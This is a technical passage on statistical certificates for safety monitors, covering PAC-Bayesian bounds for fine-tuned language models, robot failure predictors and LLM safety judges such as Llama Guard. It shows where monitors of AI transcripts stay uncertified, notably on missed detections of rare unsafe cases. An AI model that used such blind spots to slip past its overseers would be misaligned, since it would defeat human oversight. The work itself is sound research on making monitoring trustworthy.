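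For base models, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) identifies three quantities that determine such a bound: the number of weights per training token, the variance of the loss from token to token, and the accuracy lost when the weights are rounded. When developers split a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the number of weights per token stays roughly constant as models grow. The other two quantities fall, so larger models trained this way have tighter bounds. This differs from the SubLoRA comparison, where the models grew but the data set did not.

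### Short updates to pretrained models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues tested how much pretraining improves a certificate by fine-tuning GPT-2 with SubLoRA on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence is grammatical. The certified error rates were 35.3% and 38.9% when starting from pretrained weights, and 71.7% and 53.4% when starting from random weights. A coin toss would get 50%, so both certificates from random weights were worse than chance. The tasks and the compression method were the same, so the improvement came from the pretrained weights. The certificates from pretrained weights are better than chance, but that does not make them informative.

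In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained much stronger results with far shorter updates. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on code, and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights.

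They trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA. A student then generated its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student's update consisted of 3,984 numbers, and they rounded each to one of five levels. The description covers only this update, not the teacher. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. Training such a small update directly, without a teacher, lowered the certified accuracy by about 15% on average.

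The model samples its answers at random, which the usual description-length bound does not cover. Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore separated the randomness from the model. For every position in an answer, they draw a random number for each possible token, add it to the model's score for that token and pick the token with the highest total. When the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token has the same probability of being picked as in ordinary sampling. The random numbers do not depend on the model, so they can be treated as part of the case, and the answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt and these numbers.

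The certificates are lower bounds on accuracy. The table gives the code lengths and the margins that follow from the paper's formula for δ = 0.05, with 64 answers to each of 4,096 sampled prompts.

| Task | Training prompts | Code length | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 |
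| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 |

In all four domains, the fine-tuned model's certified accuracy exceeded the original model's measured accuracy, by 9 to 51 percentage points. Such a certificate is useful for deciding whether to replace the original model, since it shows that the fine-tuned model is better.

Zhu, Alur and Kang acknowledge that the certificates hold only for prompts from the training distribution and that nobody has shown the method to work for much larger models. The prior may also not be valid, because it requires that the original model was not pretrained on these prompts, and many of them come from public collections that were available well before the model's release in 2026.

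The same code lengths would be too long for the company with 10,000 transcripts. With an update of 3,426 bits and a training error of 2%, a monitor would get a certificate of about 27% from the binary-kl bound. To lower that to 5%, the engineers would have to describe the update in about 20 bytes. Bazinet and colleagues came close, with updates of 30 to 40 bytes, but those added little to what their pretrained networks could already do. With a million labelled transcripts, the update could be about 17,500 bits long and still give a 5% certificate, which is more than twice the length of the longest update in the table.

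### Certifying a monitor through a simpler one

Bazinet and colleagues certify a simpler surrogate instead of compressing the monitor, and then measure how often the surrogate and the monitor disagree. For 0-1 loss, the argument is as follows.

1. The engineers train the monitor f in any way they like. They also train a surrogate h for which a small certificate is available, such as a compressed network.
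2. If f is wrong on a case, then either h is wrong too or the two give different answers. The risk of f is therefore at most the risk of h plus the probability that they disagree.
3. Checking for disagreement requires no labels. The engineers run both predictors on unlabelled cases that played no part in training and apply the bound for a fixed predictor to the rate of disagreement.
4. By the union bound, the sum of the two limits holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

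This suits monitors because an AI assistant produces transcripts constantly, while labelling them takes reviewers' time. Suppose the company fine-tunes a large language model on all 10,000 labelled transcripts and uses the small Gibbs predictor from the earlier example, which had a certificate of 3.9%, as a surrogate. If the two disagree on 1,500 of 100,000 unlabelled transcripts, the probability of disagreement is at most 1.6%. Adding this to the surrogate's 3.9% gives the large monitor a certificate of 5.5%, with a failure probability of at most 10%. The calculation doesn't use any description of the large monitor's weights. The engineers can also use this argument to extend a Gibbs predictor's certificate to the single network that the company deploys, since they can measure how often those two disagree.

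Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network with 0.50% test error on MNIST and a larger one with 5.84% test error on CIFAR-10. Each certificate holds with 99% probability.

| Surrogate | MNIST certificate | CIFAR-10 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random part of the data, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed update to a pretrained network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
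| Gaussian posterior with a trained prior | 4.8% | 28.1% |

By comparison, a bound based on the size of the weights was vacuous by many orders of magnitude. The best results in the table come from ordinary held-out testing of the surrogate, not from a PAC-Bayesian bound. The surrogate is still useful because the monitor itself can learn from all the labelled data.

The CIFAR-10 figures are so much higher than the true error partly because the argument counts some cases twice. When the surrogate is wrong and the monitor is right, the case counts as both a surrogate error and a disagreement. The certificate therefore can't be expected to fall below twice the surrogate's risk, minus the monitor's risk. With the compressed CIFAR-10 network, whose test error was 15.0%, that floor is about 24%, even with unlimited data. The method works well only if the surrogate is nearly as good as the monitor,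 and such a surrogate may be hard to find for a difficult task.

The engineers can train the surrogate to imitate the monitor on unlabelled cases. If they also measure disagreement on the same cases, they need a further union bound over all possible surrogates. Bazinet and colleagues tried this with two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using a loss with a maximum of 0.18. For DistilBERT, the smaller model, the certificate was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. GPT-2 had a lower test loss of 0.010, but its surrogate matched it less closely and the certificate was 0.152, close to the maximum.

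A bound on disagreement can be useful even without a certified surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues reduced each weight in the two review classifiers to 4 bits, and the best versions had a disagreement bound of about 2%. A company that replaced its monitor with a compressed version that had a similar bound would know, without labelling any new transcripts, that the error rate could rise by at most about two percentage points.

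## Robot failure predictors and separate bounds on missed failures and false alarms

Every certificate so far limits an overall error rate, but an overseer usually needs separate limits on missed unsafe cases and on false alarms. The missed-detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. How tightly an overall certificate limits either rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of the monitor's cases that are unsafe.

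### Dividing by the base rate

Suppose that 100 of the company's 10,000 transcripts (1%) are unsafe and that the monitor has a certificate of 2%. A monitor that misses every unsafe transcript and flags 1% of the safe ones has a risk of 1.99%, so the certificate does not exclude it. As with any small group of cases, the missed-detection rate is at most the certificate divided by the base rate, but here that limit is 200%, which excludes nothing.

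The engineers could instead apply the PAC-Bayesian theorem to the 100 unsafe transcripts alone. This is valid because those transcripts are i.i.d. draws from the distribution of unsafe transcripts, and the average loss on them is the missed-detection rate. But the sample size falls to 100. With a divergence of 50 nats and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the kl form is 0.56, so a Gibbs predictor that misses none of the 100 gets an upper bound of 43% on its missed-detection rate. If it misses ten, the bound is 60%, which is worse than the 50% miss rate of a monitor that flags transcripts by tossing a coin. The engineers would need about 1,100 unsafe transcripts, with no misses, to certify a missed-detection rate of 5% at this divergence, which means collecting about 110,000 transcripts in all.

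Training the prior on data lowers the divergence but leaves fewer unsafe cases for the bound. If the engineers train the prior on half the transcripts and the posterior stays within 5 nats of it, the remaining 50 unsafe transcripts give a certificate of 19% at best.

### One rollout as one case

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) develops PAC-Bayesian bounds on both missed failures and false alarms in robot monitors. The robot runs a fixed control policy, such as a neural network that steers a drone. Engineers can run the policy but need not know how it works. The monitor uses the robot's camera images to predict whether the current attempt will fail.

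The images violate the i.i.d. assumption, because each resembles the one before it and the robot's own movements determine what it sees next. Farid and colleagues therefore treat a whole attempt, called a rollout, as one case:

- The engineers draw an environment, such as an arrangement of obstacles, and run the policy in it.
- If the robot fails and the monitor raised no alarm at any earlier step, the rollout counts as a missed failure.
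- If the robot succeeds and the monitor raised an alarm at any step, the rollout counts as a false alarm.
- The loss is 1 in both of these situations and 0 otherwise.

Each environment thus yields one loss. If the environments are independent, the losses are too, even if the images within a rollout depend strongly on each other. The theorem then applies unchanged, with n equal to the number of environments. Farid and colleagues took this reduction from earlier work by Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, who used it to train control policies.

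Treating each rollout as one case makes the sample smaller, since 10,000 rollouts of 100 images count as 10,000 cases rather than a million, but the bound then covers the whole attempt. A low error rate per image can still mean many interrupted rollouts. If errors were independent, a monitor that wrongly raises an alarm on one image in a thousand would interrupt 9.5% of successful rollouts of 100 images.

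Under the loss as defined, any alarm before the failure counts as correct, even one that comes too late to prevent it. The drone in the experiments took about half a second to stop, so Farid and colleagues trained its monitor to warn ten images ahead. Engineers who want a guarantee for useful warnings could count any alarm later than that as a miss, and the theorem would still apply.

### An optimal monitor that never warns

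A monitor trained to minimise its overall error may ignore rare failures even when it has unlimited data. Farid and colleagues show this with a small example. The monitor sees a number o, and there is also a hidden number ε. Both are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if o + ε is at least c. For c between −1 and 1, the monitor with the lowest possible error predicts failure exactly when o ≥ c. Their formulas give the following rates:

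| Threshold c | Failures | Overall error | Missed-detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28.1% | 21.9% | 44.4% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |

As failures become rarer, the overall error falls while the missed-detection rate rises. At c = 1, when 87.5% of cases are successes, the best monitor never predicts a failure, nor does it at any higher threshold.

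The remedy is to change what training minimises. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023) studies the balanced risk, which weights the missed-detection rate and the false-alarm rate equally whatever the base rate. The rule that minimises it flags a case whenever the probability of failure, given the monitor's input, is at least the base rate. In the example with c = 1, the monitor should raise an alarm when o is at least 0.25. It then misses 6.25% of failures and raises a false alarm in 29.5% of successes. Its overall error is 26.6%, more than twice that of the monitor that never warns, although most overseers would prefer it.

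### A bound that weights each kind of error

Let m be the missed-detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, and let m̂ and f̂ be the same rates measured on the sample. Farid and colleagues bound the weighted sum (1 − λ)·m + λ·f, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose (unrelated to the λ in Catoni's bound). Setting λ = 0 gives a bound on m alone, and setting λ = 1 gives a bound on f alone.

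To get from joint probabilities to these rates, the loss for a missed failure must be divided by the share of failures, and the loss for a false alarm by the share of successes. The true shares are unknown, and the shares in the sample are random, so a loss that used them would not fit the theorem. Farid and colleagues use lower limits on the true shares instead, p₁ for failures and p₀ for successes, which they obtain from a standard concentration inequality. They then scale the loss so that it stays between 0 and 1. With p for the smaller of the two limits, their theorem reads

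(1 − λ)·m + λ·f ≤ (1 − λ)·m̂ + λ·f̂ + (5/3)·√( (1 − p)·ln(2/δ) / (n·p) ) + C·√( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n ),

where C = λ/p₀ + (1 − λ)/p₁. The first square root accounts for the uncertainty about the shares. The second is the margin from McAllester's square-root form, multiplied by C to undo the scaling.

When λ = 0, C is 1/p₁. The theorem then bounds the probability that a case is both unsafe and passed, and divides that bound by a lower limit on the base rate. This is better than dividing the overall certificate, because false alarms no longer count. It still gives the company no useful guarantee, because the last term is 0.0204/0.01, or 204%, even if the posterior equals the prior and the engineers know that the base rate is exactly 1%.

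Farid and colleagues remark that, at a given confidence, a fixed number of cases from the rarer class is enough for a bound. This fits the first square root, which depends on n·p, but not the last term. For a given divergence, the last term is proportional to 1/(p₁√n), so if the base rate halves, engineers need four times as many cases in total, and twice as many unsafe ones, to keep it the same size. Aghbalou and colleagues found the same dependence in most earlier bounds for imbalanced classification. They note that such a bound is trivial once the base rate is at most 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 cases.

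Their own bound, for classes of limited complexity, shrinks as 1/√(np), as if the sample consisted only of the rare cases. This rate is possible because a loss that is almost always zero has a small variance. The binary kl gives PAC-Bayesian bounds a similar advantage. The next table compares three limits on the missed-detection rate for a Gibbs predictor that misses none of the 100 unsafe transcripts. It assumes a known base rate of 1% and δ = 0.05.

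| Method | KL = 0 | KL = 5 | KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem of Farid and colleagues, last term only | 204% | 258% | 540% |
| kl form for "unsafe and passed", divided by 1% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 58% |
| kl form on the 100 unsafe transcripts | 5.8% | 10.4% | 43% |

The choice of inequality changes the values in the first column by a factor of 25. None of the methods gives a useful limit at 50 nats, because 100 unsafe transcripts are too few.

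### Certificates for a drone and a robot arm

Farid and colleagues tested their method where failures were common. Their first robot was a small drone whose policy used a depth image to choose one of a set of recorded manoeuvres. The monitor was a neural network that received 20 depth images a second and used the latest four to predict a collision. In the standard setting, obstacles were placed at random and the drone crashed in 25.3% of simulated rollouts. In the second setting, more obstacles were hidden behind the first ones, and the drone crashed in 51.4%. For each setting, they used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to train the posterior and compute the certificate.

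The second robot, an arm, had to pick up one of three mugs. A rollout counted as a failure if the arm did not lift the mug or pressed on it with more than 20 newtons of force before grasping it. The researchers tested three versions of the policy, saved at different stages of training, with 5,000 simulated environments for the prior and 5,000 for the bound. They also ran both robots in the real world. When the monitor stopped the drone, they repeated the attempt without the monitor to see whether the drone would have crashed.

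| Setting | Failure rate | Certificate | Error in simulation | Hardware errors | Hardware failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 9 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 7 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 12 |

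All five certificates are lower than the failure rate, so a monitor that never warns could not meet them. They are also within three percentage points of the error in simulation, and few other certificates for actual monitors are this close. But Farid and colleagues give no value of δ for them, and a certificate is incomplete without it.

The small margins also suggest that most of the learning took place in the prior. If the training errors were close to the errors in simulation, a margin of 2.7 percentage points with 10,000 environments corresponds to about 15 nats in the numerator of the bound. With δ = 0.05, the term ln(2√n/δ) accounts for about 8 of those, which leaves less than half for the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior.

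The overall certificates give much weaker guarantees on missed failures. Dividing each certificate by the failure rate limits the share of failures missed to 51% and 30% for the drone and 70%, 58% and 29% for the arm. The arm policy that fails least often has the lowest certificate but the highest limit on missed failures, because its certificate is divided by the smallest failure rate.

Farid and colleagues also computed separate bounds on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, while varying the weight on missed failures during training. As that weight grew, the monitors missed fewer failures and raised more false alarms, and the bounds tracked both rates. They describe the bounds as close to the measured rates, but for the standard drone setting with δ = 0.05, the theorem adds at least 13 percentage points to the observed missed-failure rate, even when the divergence between posterior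 and prior is zero. The kl form of the bound, applied to about 2,530 failures, would add 2.5 points to an observed rate of 10%.

The certificates cover only new draws from the simulated distribution. For the arm, that distribution used 50 mug shapes in random sizes, colours and positions, so a low certificate gives little information about failure prediction on a mug with a new shape. Real images also differ from simulated ones.

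### What 15 or 30 trials can confirm

In the middle setting for the arm, the monitor erred in 4 of 30 hardware trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the certified bound of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials and to differences between simulated and real camera images. The small number of trials is enough to explain it, since a monitor with a true risk of 13.0% would make four or more errors in 30 trials 56% of the time, and one with the simulated risk of 10.1% would do so 36% of the time.

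For the same reason, the other hardware results do not confirm their certificates. An exact binomial calculation gives the highest risk compatible with each result at 95% confidence:

| Hardware result | Upper limit on risk | Certificates to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 15 (hypothetical) | 18.1% | 12.8%, 15.4% |
| 1 error in 15 | 27.9% | 12.8% |
| 2 errors in 15 | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| 0 errors in 30 (hypothetical) | 9.5% | 8.7%, 13.0%, 14.2% |
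| 2 errors in 30 | 19.5% | 8.7% |
| 4 errors in 30 | 28.0% | 13.0%, 14.2% |

Even a perfect record in 15 trials could not have confirmed either of the drone's certificates. The trials could only have exposed a gross failure, because the monitor would have had to err in at least 5 of 15 trials to contradict the 12.8% certificate at the 5% significance level, and in at least 8 of 30 to contradict the 13.0% certificate.

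There is even less evidence on missed failures. The drone never crashed because of a missed failure, but only two trials in the standard setting would have ended in a crash. Detecting both is compatible with a missed-detection rate of up to 78%. In the setting with hidden obstacles, the predictor detected all nine failures, which gives an upper limit of 28%. For the arm, the upper limits are 53%, 52% and 34%.

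These calculations also assume independent trials. The 30 trials for each arm policy used 18 real mugs in six fixed sets, with five trials per set. If a monitor tends to make errors on a particular mug, those errors will cluster in the trials that use that mug's set, so the 30 trials contain less information than 30 independent ones.

The counts in the table come from the conference version, where the four outcomes add up to the number of trials in every setting. A preprint copy gives 1/30 instead of 11/30 for the failures that the monitor detected with the worst arm policy. The 1/30 cannot be right, because the four fractions would then add up to 20/30.

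### Bounding all kinds of error at once

The engineers can also limit several kinds of error with one inequality. Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj, in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound* (NeurIPS 2024), let the user sort all combinations of prediction and truth into M types. For a monitor, the types might be a correct answer, a missed failure and a false alarm. Let r₁, …, r_M be the shares of the types in the sample, averaged over the posterior, and R₁, …, R_M their true probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

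Σ rⱼ·ln(rⱼ/Rⱼ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ) ) / n,

where ξ depends only on n and M. The left-hand side extends the binary kl from a coin to a die with M faces. The proof follows the earlier one, with the multinomial distribution in place of the binomial. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ln(ξ/δ) is 12.2 nats for three types, compared with 8.3 in the ordinary kl form.

Merging error types can only reduce the left-hand side, so the binary kl between rⱼ and Rⱼ obeys the same limit for each type j. The engineers can solve this inequality for an upper limit on that type's probability. These limits and the limits on every weighted sum of the probabilities all hold simultaneously, so the overseer can decide after training how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm.

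Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 rollouts end in failure. A Gibbs predictor misses 200 of the failures and raises 800 false alarms, and its divergence from the prior is 10 nats. The right-hand side is then 22.2/10,000. The alternative is to apply the ordinary kl form to each kind of error, using δ/2 for each, and add the results.

| Quantity, per rollout | In the sample | One bound for all types | Two separate bounds |
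|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| False alarms | 8.0% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| All errors | 10.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| Cost, if a miss costs 3 and a false alarm 1 | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.187 |

The separate bounds are slightly tighter for each kind of error because their logarithmic terms are smaller, but the joint bound is tighter for sums of the two because both kinds of error cannot be at their upper limits together. If the engineers know that a quarter of rollouts fail, the joint bound limits the missed-detection rate to 12.3%, compared with 8% in the sample.

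They can also avoid relying on a known failure rate. Adams and colleagues allow types that distinguish between different correct answers, so the engineers can use four types: caught failures, missed failures, false alarms and successes without an alarm. The divergence between the observed and true shares is then at least the observed share of failures times kl(m̂‖m). It follows that

kl(m̂‖m) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ) ) / n₁,

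where n₁ is the number of failures in the sample. This is almost the same as applying the theorem to the failures alone, except that ln(ξ/δ) is now 16.4 nats. In the example, it limits the missed-detection rate to 12.5%. For the company with 100 unsafe transcripts, none of them missed, and a divergence of 50 nats, the limit is 49% instead of 43%. A more elaborate theorem cannot make up for the lack of unsafe cases.

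Adams and colleagues tested their bound on small neural networks, with weights of 1 and 3 for the two kinds of error. On handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the bound on the weighted error was 0.264, compared with 0.153 in the sample. On HAM10000, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, it was 0.838, compared with 0.613. They intended the higher weight for missed cancers and precancers, although their notation, read literally, assigns it to false alarms. If we follow their intention, the trained classifier's missed cases made up 20% of all the photographs. A classifier that flagged every photograph would then have had a weighted error of at most 0.80 in the sample, so a bound of 0.838 gives no reason to prefer the trained classifier.

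The joint bound also had mixed results against separate bounds. Adams and colleagues measured the size of the region of error probabilities that each method could not rule out. The joint bound's region was smaller for the digits and larger for the skin lesions. In nine artificial cases, the joint bound did better in four, worse in three and about the same in two.

An overseer may prefer a single figure for the worse of the two error rates. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, divide the cases into groups and bound the weighted average of the groups' risks, using the allowed weights that make this average largest. Each group's weight can be at most 1/α times its reference weight, where α is a parameter. If the groups are safe and unsafe cases, each with a reference weight of ½, then α = 1 gives the plain average of the two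 error rates and α = ½ gives the larger one. One version of the bound is disintegrated, so it applies to a single drawn predictor. The groups could also be types of attack, as long as the sample contains enough cases of each.

### Reliable robots and scarce failures

Farid and colleagues tested policies that failed in at least one rollout in eight. They acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate would be much harder and might require a very large number of samples. The number depends on the bound. Suppose that the monitor misses no failures, the divergence is zero and δ = 0.05. To certify a missed-detection rate of at most 10%, their theorem would need about 700 million rollouts just to bring its last term down to 10%. The kl form applied to the failures would need 54 failures, or about 54,000 rollouts. With a divergence of 50 nats, it would need about 540,000 rollouts.

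Developers of newer robot monitors mostly report measured performance. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only a policy's planned movements, measuring how large they are and how well each plan agrees with the previous one. On unseen tasks, it was better than earlier methods at detecting failures early, according to standard measures of accuracy and timeliness, but these measures are not upper bounds on risk. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that its monitor, Sentinel, has no formal guarantee of detecting failures. Such a guarantee would require both successful and failed rollouts for calibration.

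Successful rollouts are usually easier to collect than failed ones, so false alarms are easier to limit than missed failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when a score for unusual observations and a score for uncertain actions both exceed their thresholds. With thresholds set by conformal prediction, a calibration method whose guarantee differs from a PAC-Bayesian one, FIPER rarely raised false alarms. It still predicted 91% of failures, but that rate was measured, not guaranteed.

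If a monitor raises an alarm only when both scores are high, its false-alarm rate is no higher than that of the better score alone, but its missed-detection rate can be as high as the sum of the two scores' rates. Raising an alarm when either score is high swaps these limits between the two error types. Separate certificates for two monitors can therefore be combined under either rule without new data, although a union bound is needed to ensure that the certificates hold together.

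Separate certificates also let the engineers collect unsafe cases from another source. Suppose the company obtains 1,115 unsafe transcripts, for example from an archive of confirmed incidents, and the Gibbs predictor misses none of them. At a divergence of 50 nats, its certified missed-detection rate is 5%. If it also flags 1% of 9,900 safe transcripts, its certified false-alarm rate is 2.5%. Each certificate fails with a probability of at most 5%. The archive can have any ratio of unsafe to safe transcripts, but its unsafe transcripts must be a random sample of those the monitor will process, which is a strong assumption.

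The engineers can then calculate the expected errors for any base rate. With a million transcripts, 1% of them unsafe, the monitor would on average miss at most 500 unsafe transcripts and flag at most 24,750 safe ones. As few as 28% of its alarms would be genuine. If only 0.1% of transcripts were unsafe, that share could fall to 3.7%, although both certificates would be unchanged. Reviewers could then have to read about 27 flagged transcripts to find each unsafe one.

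## Language-model safety judges

Many monitors that read an AI assistant's transcripts are themselves language models. A safety judge, or guardrail model, receives a conversation and a list of hazard categories and generates a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are two families of such models. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply description-length bounds to such judges, using the same labelled examples to train a judge and to compute its certificate. Their setting is close to the example of the company with 10,000 transcripts.

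### The risk of a judge

The judge watches a generator, the model whose answers need checking. Let x be a prompt from some distribution, y the generator's response, and z the correct verdict on the pair. Lamb and colleagues define the risk of a judge h as

R_G(h) = E[ loss( h(x, y), z ) ],

where the average is over prompts and over the generator's responses to them. The generator's weights, its sampling procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts all have to stay fixed, because each of them affects which pairs the judge sees. The prompts may include attacks, provided that the sample contains them in the same proportion as future use.

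The experiments used four public benchmarks. Three contain responses from a generator, and the fourth, OpenAI Moderation, contains only user prompts.

| Benchmark | Examples for training and certificate | Test examples | What the judge assesses | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 196 | Responses to jailbreak attempts | Ten open-weight models |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 336 | User prompts alone | None |
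| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 1,925 | Prompt and response together | Mistral-7B |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 33,396 | Responses | Alpaca-7B |

A certificate computed on BeaverTails bounds a judge's error rate only on Alpaca-7B's responses to that benchmark's prompts, so a new generator requires a new certificate. Egida's responses come from a mixture of ten models, and its certificate applies to that mixture rather than to any one of the models.

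### From a frozen judge to a certificate

The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a guardrail model and freeze its weights.
2. Add a small adaptor, a set of trainable numbers that modify the frozen weights, and fine-tune it in the usual way on all the labelled examples.
3. Round the adaptor's numbers to a few levels (quantisation).
4. Store the result in a file, and compress the file with Brotli, a lossless compressor, if that makes it shorter.
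5. Count the bits.
6. Rebuild the judge from the file, measure its error on the same labelled examples, and evaluate the bound.

The prior gives each judge a weight that halves with every extra bit in its description, as with the codes discussed earlier. The posterior puts all its weight on the rebuilt judge, so the certificate applies to the one judge the company deploys. For the last step, Lamb and colleagues use the version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once. This version gives the same value as the kl form, except that its logarithmic term, ln((2 + √(2n))/δ), is slightly smaller. They set δ to 0.05 throughout.

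The size of the certificate depends mainly on the adaptor. Even with the thinnest possible matrices (rank 1), ordinary LoRA has about 700,000 trainable numbers for the smallest Llama judge. LoRA-XS first decomposes each frozen matrix W₀ into its main directions, approximately UΣVᵀ, and trains only a small square matrix that mixes them. TinyLoRA goes further and builds that small matrix from fixed random matrices P₁, …, P_u:

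W = W₀ + UΣ( v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u )Vᵀ.

Only the u numbers in v are trainable. In the tied version, all the matrices in one layer share the same v, so with u = 1, fine-tuning a judge with 8 billion weights and 32 layers means choosing 32 numbers.

### What the code has to contain

The file must contain everything that depends on the labelled examples and is needed to rebuild the judge. Lamb and colleagues count the following:

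- the rounded numbers, at 2 or 4 bits each;
- the scales, which convert the stored integers back into real numbers, at 16 bits each;
- the random seed that generates the matrices P₁, …, P_u;
- one bit that records whether the file is compressed;
- up to 5 bits for the choice among as many as 22 configurations, since they report the best certificate for each type of adaptor.

A short prefix gives the file's length, so that no valid description is the beginning of another. The frozen weights, the matrices U, Σ and V and the decoding program add nothing to the description's length, because they do not depend on the labels. The same rule applies when engineers adapt a judge by prompting. The description has to include the instruction if it was selected for its performance on the sample, but not if it was written before anyone looked at the sample.

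The frozen judge adds nothing to the bound's complexity term only if its developers did not train it on the certified examples. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such training. But the benchmarks are public, and two of them date from 2023, before either family of judges was released. If a developer did include BeaverTails in a judge's training data, that judge's certificate on BeaverTails is invalid, no matter how short the adaptor is.

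For very small adaptors, the scales take up most of the file. With u = 1 and 2 bits per number, the 32 numbers of the 8B Llama judge take 64 bits. Giving each layer its own scale adds 32 × 16 = 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues introduce LoRA-GT, which uses a single scale for all the layers and reduces the file to 64 + 16 = 80 bits.

### The certificate for an 80-bit adaptor

Suppose that this adaptor errs on 15% of the 792 Egida examples. The length prefix adds 11 bits, which brings the total to 91 bits, or 63.1 nats. The logarithmic term adds 6.7 nats for n = 792 and δ = 0.05, so the right-hand side of the kl form is 69.8/792 = 0.0881. The bound on the true error rate R is the largest value that satisfies kl(0.15‖R) ≤ 0.0881, which is 33.5%. With a separate scale for each layer, the same 15% error rate on the examples would give a bound of about 65%.

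The remaining 16 bits, 10 for a seed such as 42 and 6 for the compression flag and the choice of configuration, raise the certificate to 35.1%. Lamb and colleagues report 38.2% for this judge. They do not tabulate its error on the certified examples, but an error of about 17.5% would account for the difference. The judge's test error was lower, at 14.3% (28 errors in 196 examples), but a judge with a true risk of 17.5% would make 28 or fewer errors on a test set of that size about one time in seven.

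The PAC-Bayesian theorem's advantage over the union bound is that it can exploit a spread-out posterior. Here the posterior is a single judge, so the calculation does not need the theorem. The weighted union bound, with ln(1/δ) in place of the longer logarithmic term, gives 32.9% instead of 33.5%. Engineers could also count the possible adaptors directly. Two bits per number allow only the levels −1, 0 and 1, so there are at most 3³² × 2¹⁶, or about 10²⁰, adaptors. Giving each one an equal share of δ yields 30.2%.

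### Results for five judges

Lamb and colleagues tested two Llama Guard 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and three Qwen3Guard models, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. The next table shows the range of results across these five judges under 0-1 loss. Test errors are for the rounded adaptors.

| Benchmark | LoRA, test error | LoRA-XS, certificate | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA-GT, certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
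| Egida | 8.7–11.2% | 96.1–99.6% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8.0–11.6% | 88.5–96.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 10.6–11.8% | 31.5–39.7% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 14.0–14.6% | 21.3–24.3% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

LoRA-GT gave the lowest certificate for every judge on every benchmark. Ordinary LoRA had the lowest test errors, but Lamb and colleagues report all its certificates as 1.000 and call them vacuous. On BeaverTails, its descriptions took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, so even 300,000 examples were too few for a useful certificate. For the shortest of these descriptions and a training error of 15%, the kl form gives an error bound of about 93%, which is also too high to be useful.

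The size of the judge affected the certificate much less than the length of the adaptor's description did. On Egida, the certificate was 36.7% for the Qwen judge with 0.6 billion weights and 36.0% for the one with 8 billion. This is because the frozen weights add nothing to the description length, and the adaptor's description gets only slightly longer as the number of layers grows.

A judge's description length adds less to its certificate when there are more examples. With a 96-bit description and a 16% training error, the certificate is 36.4% for Egida's 792 examples but only 16.9% for BeaverTails' 300,567. The BeaverTails certificates are therefore close to the judges' actual error rates. Further compression could hardly improve them, but reducing the judges' mistakes could.

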